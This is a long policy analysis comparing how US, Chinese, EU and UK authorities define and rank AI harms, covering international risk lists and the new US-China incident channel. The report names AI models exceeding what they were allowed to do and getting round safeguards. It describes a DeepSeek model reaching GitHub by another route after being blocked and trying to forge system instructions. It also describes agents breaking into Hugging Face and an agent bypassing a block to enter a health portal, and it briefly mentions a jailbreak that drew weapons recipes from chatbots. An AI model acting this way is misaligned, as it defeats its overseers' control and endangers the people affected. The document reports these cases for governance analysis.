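- Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, with independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
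- Moonshot reduced the hacking capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, carried out security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3 in stages.

SemiAnalysis found much less disclosure before then. It examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests for a frontier text model that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The companies may have tested privately, and the report gives no comparable American figures, so the 3.6% doesn't measure how far China lags behind.

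Thorbecke's examples mostly came after SemiAnalysis stopped counting, so both accounts can be right. It is less clear why the Chinese companies changed. Their models had improved, as Xu's theory requires, but OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, and American executives had spent September warning about loss of control. The Chinese companies could have reacted to those events, or to customers abroad, without finding anything new in their own models.

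Chinese technical papers suggest that developers had already encountered some of the risks when Xu spoke. Colville describes DeepSeek as the most forthcoming developer in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. After DeepSeek's developers denied one of its models access to the code-sharing site GitHub, the model reached the site by another route. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai reported agents that looked for answers outside the test. None of the technical papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or attacking another company, so Xu may still be right about the most serious incidents.

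Outsiders might not hear about such an incident, because Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. Chinese officials could therefore become much more worried about loss of control before anyone abroad saw the evidence.

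Britain and the EU don't fit Xu's theory well. Most models that could power agents capable of autonomous hacking come from American or Chinese developers, yet the EU requires signatories of its Code to assess loss of control, and Britain's AISI tests for it. AISI can do this because developers give it access to their models. China has no equivalent. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes mainly represented the country abroad and did not seem set up to test frontier models. Access to the most capable models may affect how a government ranks harms more than whether its own developers built them.

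In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, describes Chinese laboratories as fast followers that expect to build on American work on alignment and security. The gap could therefore persist, because a company that expects someone else to solve the problem might keep spending little on it, however good its models become.

### Industrial interest

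Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed and sell access. A rule that treated open weights as a hazard would therefore burden Chinese companies more. Huawei's Xu Zhijun presented openness as an advantage, saying that the progress of Chinese models is relatively transparent because most are open source, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), a news report on a Q&A that Huawei published.

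Commercial interest doesn't seem to decide which harms Chinese officials name. TC260 has warned about open-weight models since 2025, and its latest Framework says that users can remove the models' safeguards. Commercial interest may have more influence on binding rules, since China's filing requirements don't mention developers who only publish a model for download. But the CAC wrote those requirements to control public services, so the omission could instead come from its history as a content regulator.

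American companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put the United States behind Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, the head of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War". Scale later built the chemistry benchmark for the federal testing centre. The article concedes that some advocates of this view have legitimate concerns, and lobbying alone doesn't show that it changed officials' list of harms.

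The contrast between China's open models and America's closed ones is also weakening. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leaders of Chinese laboratories said they faced no government pressure to close their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced ones. If Chinese companies start selling access to their best models, they will have the same commercial reasons as OpenAI to call downloadable models dangerous.

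### Rivalry

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow the development of the most capable models. He also urged Washington to keep its lead over China, and wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the slowdown.

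Two days later, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposals a "coordinated play". Its editorial argued that the companies wanted to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Global Times, another state-backed paper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Global Times also objected that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control.

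The first accusation has some basis, because Amodei openly proposed measures to slow Chinese developers. The claim about investors is a guess about motives, which Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) supports by pointing out that the same companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares. That shows the executives had something to gain, but they could also have been frightened.

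Beijing rejected the proposal but warned of the same hazard. On the day of the China Daily editorial, TC260 published Framework 3.0, which warns about AI that improves itself, one of Amodei's main reasons for caution. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the Americans of "fearmongering" that day, but the next day, according to ETV Bharat, he urged stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". China Daily also called for the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone. So in China, the rivalry affected whose remedies officials would accept more than which dangers they recognised.

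In Washington, many people treat China's progress as the main danger. Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge. Anyone who sees losing the lead as the worst outcome will prefer safety measures that don't slow developers down. Trump's June order fits this preference because it provides for tests of AI models' hacking skill but rules out mandatory licensing.

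Amodei's argument depends on the size of the American lead. He writes that if the Americans slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that American anxiety about China is largely psychological, because Chinese models have consistently scored well behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

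She also disputes the advantages that supposedly let China catch up. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips and memory China lacks, so she argues that China couldn't turn its extra electricity into a decisive lead during a slowdown.

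Qi cites Stanford's AI Index, which found a much smaller gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. Public tests can also understate China's capabilities, since Alibaba holds back a stronger model. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the dilemma is real, because each country has reason to keep going if the other does. However, he doubts that being first to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would let China disable America's nuclear forces, and he says nuclear specialists find that idea hard to accept.

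Competition also explains entries that are on neither the British nor the EU list. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a risk, and CAISI tests for Chinese state narratives. CAISI's worry has a factual basis. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that in an audit by NewsGuard, which tracks false claims, five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct false pro-Beijing claims 60% of the time in English. The audit used only ten claims and tested Western models on only two of them. China and the US will probably keep these entries even if their models become equally capable, and a smaller gap could make both governments more suspicious.

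### Politics at home

Domestic politics has had its clearest effect in the United States. Discrimination, privacy and workers' rights disappeared from the main federal lists because Trump replaced Biden, not because research had shown that these harms were becoming rarer.

The evidence on weapons changed during 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan still covered weapons, but Trump's June 2026 order covered only hacking.

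California's lawmakers had access to the same research as the White House, dealt with the same companies and were also bound by the First Amendment. Yet they required large developers to plan for risks from weapons and loss of control, while the federal government imposed no such duty. The difference must come largely from who held office and what they wanted.

Elections don't explain every change. On 14 September 2026 Trump called concern about AI a "global warming scam", and 15 days later he signed an accord that mentions biosecurity and unintended hacking. Britain's Labour government had been in office for seven months when it renamed AISI and removed bias from the institute's remit. Andy Burnham moved loss of control up the agenda after AISI's directors briefed him, which is closer to a response to evidence. China has no competitive national elections, yet TC260 has revised its list every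 year.

Domestic politics therefore gives no reason to expect the four governments' rankings to converge steadily or to differ permanently. A new American president could restore discrimination to the federal list in January 2029 as quickly as Trump removed it.

### Do the experts agree?

Brian Tse, who founded the AI safety group Concordia AI in Beijing, said that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks," as quoted by CNA. He thinks the two sides differ in how they frame the risks and which ones they put first.

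Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, is an example of the agreement Tse describes. On 30 September he warned Communist Party officials in Study Times, a newspaper of the party's training school, that AI could cause a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. According to Colville, he argued that nobody should deploy superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that people can control it, a view many researchers in London or San Francisco would share.

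But Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference report, which treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks because they already cause considerable harm. It describes the triggers of catastrophic risks as insufficiently understood. The two texts are compatible, since a disaster can be both the worst possibility and the least certain one, but a government that funds only the most pressing risks would neglect catastrophic ones.

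Surveys suggest it is too strong to say that experts "largely agree", even without comparing countries. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts each chose their top three concerns from 24 risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of the lists, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

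A more serious objection to Tse is that governments, not experts, decide what counts as a harm. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, put political security first among his six AI risks. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction. Shared terms can also hide differences between governments. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* explains that "controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's reference to "loss of control" in July 2026 was his first known use of the phrase for AI specifically.

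Priorities also affect what models will do. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that its testers used a simple jailbreak to get instructions for anthrax, fentanyl and explosives from DeepSeek-R1, and similar recipes from an Alibaba chatbot. This took about five minutes. The testers study media, not weapons, but the result is what one would expect from Chinese rules that require testing chatbots mainly on prohibited content. Even full agreement between Chinese and American experts about biological weapons might not make the chatbots safer.

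Tse's view fits weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control fairly well, because evidence could persuade either government to rank them higher. It doesn't fit political content, because Chinese and American officials can agree on every fact about a chatbot's answer and still disagree about whether it did harm.

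## Which shared lists of AI hazards already exist, and who accepts them?

Several international lists of AI hazards already exist, and Chinese and Western experts worked together on most of them. None binds any of the four governments. The lists sort hazards differently, so the same event can fall into different categories depending on the list.

### The report that began at Bletchley

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a regular scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sorts hazards by how the harm comes about. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the assessment, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition.

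| Category | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market, effects on human autonomy |

In the hospital example, the gang's ransomware attack is malicious use, while an agent that breaks in by itself is a malfunction. An official could apply this rule to most cases fairly easily, because it depends mainly on whether a person meant harm.

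The third category, systemic risks, is more confusing because EU law uses the same term for different harms. Under EU law, a model that could help someone make a nerve agent poses a systemic risk. Bengio's report classes that danger as malicious use and uses "systemic" for risks to jobs and human autonomy.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright. The 2026 edition drops these subjects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, and its writers expect others, including the UN's scientific panel, to cover the broader ones. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to a long consultation. Britain's AISI, which runs the secretariat with the Canadian research institute Mila, doesn't work on bias either.

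More than 30 governments and international organisations, including China, the EU and the UK, nominated advisers to the report. The United States is not on the published list of nominators. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a Substack post by Equitable Futures, reports that the US government backed the first edition but declined to back the second. The post is openly hostile to that decision, but the list is consistent with its account. Researchers at American universities still helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reviewed it.

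China's nomination is weaker support than it looks, because the advisers gave only technical feedback and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, including two from the United States, two from China, one from the UK and ten from EU countries. The members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

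The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published two main texts. The first, its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026, groups its findings into seven domains, such as the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The domains mix benefits with risks and are not ranked by priority. They suit a broad survey, but a regulator would learn little from filing an incident under "science, health, education and agriculture".

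Some of the panel's groupings also don't match the four governments' lists. The panel treats bias, deception and loss of control as examples of alignment failure, in which an AI system's behaviour departs from human goals and values. By that reasoning, a hiring tool that marks down one ethnic group and an agent that escapes a test are both alignment failures, but the EU's Code of Practice handles them separately.

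The panel also covers censorship, but from the opposite perspective to China's regulators. It cites a 37-country study that found language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. Two Chinese scientists sit on the panel, but its members agree only broadly with its findings and need not endorse every point.

The second text is the September brief on the Hugging Face intrusion, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The word "reliably" matters because OpenAI did eventually stop its agents, but the panel considers this no assurance that people could stop more capable systems. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

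The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's record of the vote. Newsday reports that China and US allies in Europe voted in favour, while an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. That objection concerns the UN's role and doesn't show that the United States disputes the hazards.

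On the day the panel released its brief, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human control and called for an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Loss of human control was the only hazard they addressed.

### MIT's 24 risks

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a database of risks that researchers extracted from existing frameworks. Its sources are mainly academic and industry classifications, whereas AIR 2024 drew on government and company policies. At its launch in 2024, the repository held 777 risks from 43 documents. The team sorted the risks by cause and by subject. The classification by cause covers whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether they acted on purpose, and whether the risk arose before or after release. The classification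 by subject has seven domains, divided into 24 narrower categories.

The survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier used these 24 risks. The experts also estimated how bad each could become by 2030. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports these results:

- If governments and companies add no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.
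- The five with the most severe expected harm are dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states), weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.
- With practical, cost-effective safeguards, every risk still has more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stay above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality.

MIT uses "catastrophic" to mean, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. California's law sets a much lower threshold for the same word, at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

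The probabilities are also more useful for comparing risks with each other than for predicting the future. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But they aren't independent, since an attack with an AI-designed virus could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The combined chance must therefore be lower, though the separate figures don't show by how much.

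The survey's comparison is hard to apply to the four governments because MIT treats cyberattacks and weapons as one risk, so it can't show whether Trump's June order, which covers hacking but not weapons, has its priorities right. None of the four governments tests for or punishes competitive dynamics, perhaps because they are competing themselves.

MIT's list also conflicts with Chinese practice on political content. One of the 24 risks covers disinformation, surveillance and influence, and its definition includes using AI for "automated censorship". Refusing to discuss an event the party censors could help a chatbot pass its Chinese assessment, but the same refusal would be a harm under MIT's list.

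No government has adopted the 24 risks, but the survey panel included policymakers from national governments, staff of the British and South Korean AI institutes, and academics from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### A Chinese-led list for readers abroad

The World Internet Conference published its five risk areas in November 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme with Zeng Yi, and the contributors include the British Standards Institution and two French groups, SaferAI and the GPAI Policy Lab. But everyone who wrote the text works for a Chinese university or institute or for the conference itself. No American university or AI developer is among the contributors. According to a note, the conclusions do not represent the position of any institution or country.

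The conference's list is surprisingly unlike the assessment that a Chinese chatbot must pass. The list's information area covers false and misleading content but has no entry for subversion or harm to the national image. The list also doesn't include export controls as a hazard, though TC260 lists them as a risk. The closest passage, about banks that depend on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models, comes from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The list seems to omit or soften the entries that foreign readers would be least likely to accept.

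The writers partly use incident counts to judge which of the five areas are most pressing. A monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards reported in the media in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. The 2026 total passed 4,600 by the end of August. The conference acknowledges that more news coverage doesn't prove more harm. Incident counts also give more weight to frequent harms such as fraud, because disasters that haven't happened yet aren't counted.

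The paper also sets priorities by how urgent a case is and how far-reaching its consequences could be. A frequent but local harm calls for a quick response, while one that could be widespread and irreversible calls for tests before release. The paper gives no numerical thresholds for either.

### Red lines and research plans

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving the people who check for the other four. The signatories included Bengio and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang.

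This is the shortest of the lists and the closest to what all four governments already name. It omits discrimination, jobs, false information and political content, the subjects on which the governments disagree. At a later meeting in London in April 2026, the group warned that AI was lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology, as the World Internet Conference notes.

The group has no official standing, and its red lines would need more work before anyone could enforce them. The line on cyberattacks applies to autonomous attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted autonomously, but nobody has defined a "serious" loss or been given the job of deciding whether they crossed the line. The hospital gang's attack wouldn't cross it, because people direct it.

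The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, often mentioned alongside the red lines, also drew in scientists from China, the United States and Europe. It lists research problems in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Such a list is easier to agree on than a list of hazards, since researchers who rank dangers differently may still need the same tests.

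### The network of national institutes

The closest thing to a shared official testing body began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

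China wasn't a founding member and didn't take part in the network's first three joint tests:

- In November 2024, testers tried Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.
- In the second exercise, they checked in ten languages whether models' safeguards held up on subjects such as crime and privacy.
- In July 2025, they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

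None of the three exercises covered chemical or biological weapons, or loss of control. Institutes probably find it easier to share questions about fraud than about pathogens, and Britain and the US have tested models' biological skills together outside the network. The exercises were also largely about method, such as whether testers in different countries get the same result from the same model. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. Its members have agreed more on how to test models than on which harms matter most.

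China has backed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it, and its stated purposes include safe and fair AI.

### What the Paris refusal shows

| Joint effort | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
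| Network of institutes, November 2024 | Founding member | Not a founding member | Founding member | Founding member |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Advisers to the 2026 safety report | Not listed | Nominated | Nominated | Nominated |

The US joined the first two efforts under Biden but not the last two under Trump. China's participation can't fully explain the change, because the US signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

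About 60 countries signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It covered access to AI, work, energy use and market concentration, and had much less on weapons or loss of control than the Bletchley text. The UK declined to sign, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. The US also declined and gave no detailed reason, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

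The two governments therefore refused the same text for different reasons. The UK wanted it to say more about security, and three days later renamed its institute to reflect that concern. The US was wary of rules in general. Their refusal is better evidence of a dislike of broad social agendas than of any disagreement about dangerous hazards, which the statement hardly covered. It also shows the drawback of a long list, since each added subject gives some government a reason to stay out.

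### Scientists' lists and legal lists

Scientists can sign a list without their governments' approval, which helps explain how Chinese and American researchers agreed on red lines that their governments haven't adopted. They can also use words such as "serious" and leave the details for later. A law needs a definition that settles disputed cases, someone to apply it, and a consequence. California's law has all three, so a developer there must report a death caused by a model that evaded its control, whereas the researchers' red lines don't require any report.

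The Bletchley Declaration falls between the two. Governments signed it, which gives it political weight, but it created no legal duties.

The expert survey's results don't by themselves legally require regulators in any of the four jurisdictions to act, although MIT points out that most established systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action.

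A government would also need to record cases under a list's headings. The World Internet Conference scored 24 countries on public evidence of their readiness for frontier AI risks, and found that only six had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

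## What have the United States and China agreed to name and report?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. By early December neither government had published a definition of an incident, and they still used different names for the technology. They have found it easier to agree that people, rather than AI, should make certain military decisions.

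### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but accounts differ on what the delegations discussed. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, lists the topics as the risks of AI technologies, global governance and issues of mutual concern, while Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the talks as focused on military applications.

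Brookings also calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the CAC and the industry ministry took part in supporting roles. In its view, Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. With such different members and aims, the two delegations were unlikely to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability.

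In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the state broadcaster CCTV recalled in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Both governments already understood what a nuclear launch is, so neither had to classify a model, set a threshold or disclose a test. The understanding doesn't cover software that advises the person making the decision.

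### Two names for one dialogue

Official talks on AI then stopped for two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. The two presidents agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements.

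In July Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the United States and China to try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). On 20 September Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* (2026).

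Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and a channel in Washington days later. The two governments published nearly identical sentences about them, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes one after the other:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
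| Channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and continued to write "AI". On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", according to CCTV.

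Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so the new American usage can confuse readers. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for today's military AI. The same article quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubts that humanity could control "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter". A Chinese official who received a message about an "SI incident" might wonder which kind it concerned, though one follow-up question would settle that.

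The missing definition of "incident" is a bigger problem. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House didn't say what would count as one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained what kind of notice each side would give the other. Xinhua's announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses the looser phrase "AI-related incidents". Political deepfakes are certainly AI-related, and Chinese regulators treat them as a harm, so under the published wording Beijing could raise one through the channel and Washington could reply that it doesn't qualify.

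American officials also set limits immediately. AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Trump as saying the day after Xi's visit, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

It's unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it had already started. More than a month later, Bessent still spoke only of an agreement to establish it.

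### Liu Chong's questions

Shortly after the Washington summit, the Chinese researcher Liu Chong proposed that the two countries begin with a common language for AI risks. Liu directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자' 美에 제안* summarises his argument from a report in the South China Morning Post.

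Liu doesn't ask the two countries to adopt the same industrial policy or to share core technology and model parameters. He wants terms and criteria that officials, companies and researchers on both sides would understand in the same way, and he gives three questions they should settle:

- At what point does an AI system's independent behaviour become dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
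- When should growing risk lead a developer to slow or stop training?

Liu's first two questions are about definitions. The Hugging Face break-in shows why he asks them, since one list classes it as loss of control and another as a cyberattack. If the two governments agreed on an answer to his second question, they could report such an event through the channel even if they classified it differently.

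Answering his third question would take much more than a shared vocabulary, because any answer would define when companies should stop. Trump had just told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Washington would see a glossary that included a stopping point as the kind of control Kratsios had rejected.

Liu is wary of fixed red lines because he thinks AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He prefers a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. That is sensible for training decisions but less so for an alert channel, because the duty officer who decides whether to call Beijing needs a fixed rule.

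CICIR has no single view on this. Li Yan, who heads its institute for technology and cybersecurity, wants the two countries to draw red lines around high-risk behaviour and set up early warnings and incident notification. In the HK01 article *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li also lists floods of false information, cyberattacks and military AI among the dangers that cross borders.

Some of Liu's other proposals favour China. He complains that many leading American models are closed and says American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks. The ministry linked to his institute made a similar complaint about closed models after the Hugging Face break-in. Washington could accept the common terms without accepting his demand about disclosure, though an official who distrusts the source may reject both.

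Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to Tsinghua's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). The two sides' glossaries are separate, and neither government has adopted them.

### What would trigger a call?

Before the November round, American specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, had different incidents in mind. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or financial damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson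 distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

These ideas lead to different decisions. The table applies them to five cases, assuming each time that the developer or attacker was in one country and the victim in the other. In one case, CCTV reported that an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data met a security block in June 2026, got around it and entered a government health portal. In another, CNN reported in September that a chatbot had led American military analysts to mistake a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. CCTV, retelling the story, said that American forces had begun preparing to board when an officer checked the report.

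| Case | Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: accident in research, or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Yes | Probably not | Accident |
| Agent enters the Australian health portal | Yes | Probably not | Unclear, since the agent was at work and not in a test |
| Agent shuts down a hospital by mistake | Yes | Yes | Accident, if it happened during research |
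| Ransomware gang uses a chatbot against a hospital | No, a person directed it | Yes | Deliberate attack |
| Military chatbot misreads a ship's cargo | No | No, an officer caught it | Neither |

The last case is arguably the most dangerous for two nuclear powers, and none of the three descriptions covers it. Sisson said both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems, but a wrong cargo report is a very different kind of incident.

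The channel is poorly suited to reporting deliberate attacks. A government is unlikely to notify the other about its own hackers, and it may not know about a criminal gang until the victim complains. Accidents are easier to report because neither side intended them, but a prompt report could still reveal sensitive information. The agents that reached Hugging Face used a previously unknown software flaw, and an early, detailed warning about such a flaw would also give the other country's intelligence service the information to exploit it. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

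### Reporting at home first

Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expected them to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing safety institutions or in new bodies.

China is closer on the first point, at least for break-ins, because its companies must already report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. A model deceiving its evaluators without breaking into anything might not count as such an incident. In the United States, the federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary. California requires incident reports, but they go to a state office, and no federal rule requires developers to report incidents to the officials who would run the channel.

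The two militaries have written rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and officers meet every year to review how each side has followed them. The latest meeting took place in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two sides can therefore argue about whether a particular manoeuvre broke a rule, which they can't do in the AI channel because it has no such rules.

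### The November round

Analysts had low expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

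Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned the alert channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

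It's hard to see which tests the two countries would exchange. The main American test of hacking skill is classified, and China's compulsory assessment mostly covers prohibited content. Agent hijacking might be a more practical place to start, since CAISI has published results on it and Chinese officials are drafting rules for agents.

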